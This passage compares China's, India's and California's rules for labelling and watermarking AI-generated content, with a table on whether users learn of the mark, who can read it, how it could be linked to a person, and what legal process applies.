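China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require a hidden label in the file's metadata with the provider's name or code and a number for the content. A user can ask for output without a visible label. The provider may agree if it explains the user's duty to label the content and keeps logs, including who received the content, for at least six months. Chinese rules on synthetic media from 2023 already required providers to verify users' real identities. The logs kept on people who ask to omit the visible label can therefore be used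 to trace a picture without one to a verified person.

India amended its rules for online services in February 2026. Services that generate synthetic content must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier that points to the service. They must also warn users that if they misuse the service, it may disclose their identity to a victim who complains, in accordance with the law.

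| | California | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the user learn of the mark? | The law is public, and users can choose to add a visible label | Providers must explain labelling in the user agreement | Services must inform users of the rules |
| Who can read it? | Anyone, through a detector that withholds personal data | Anyone who can read the metadata, and platforms must check it | Anyone who can read the metadata |
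| What could connect it to a name? | The unique identifier, if the provider keeps matching records | The content number and logs, with verified accounts | The unique identifier, if the service keeps matching records |
| What legal process applies? | Mainly other laws on access to company records | Mainly other laws on access to company records | Other laws, with disclosure to victims mentioned explicitly |

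All three are more open than the printer arrangement because anyone can read the rules, and none requires the mark itself to contain the user's name. The last row has the weakest answers because labelling laws mostly leave it to a country's general rules on police powers and data to determine who can access the provider's records. The same mark can therefore expose its user far more in one country than in another.
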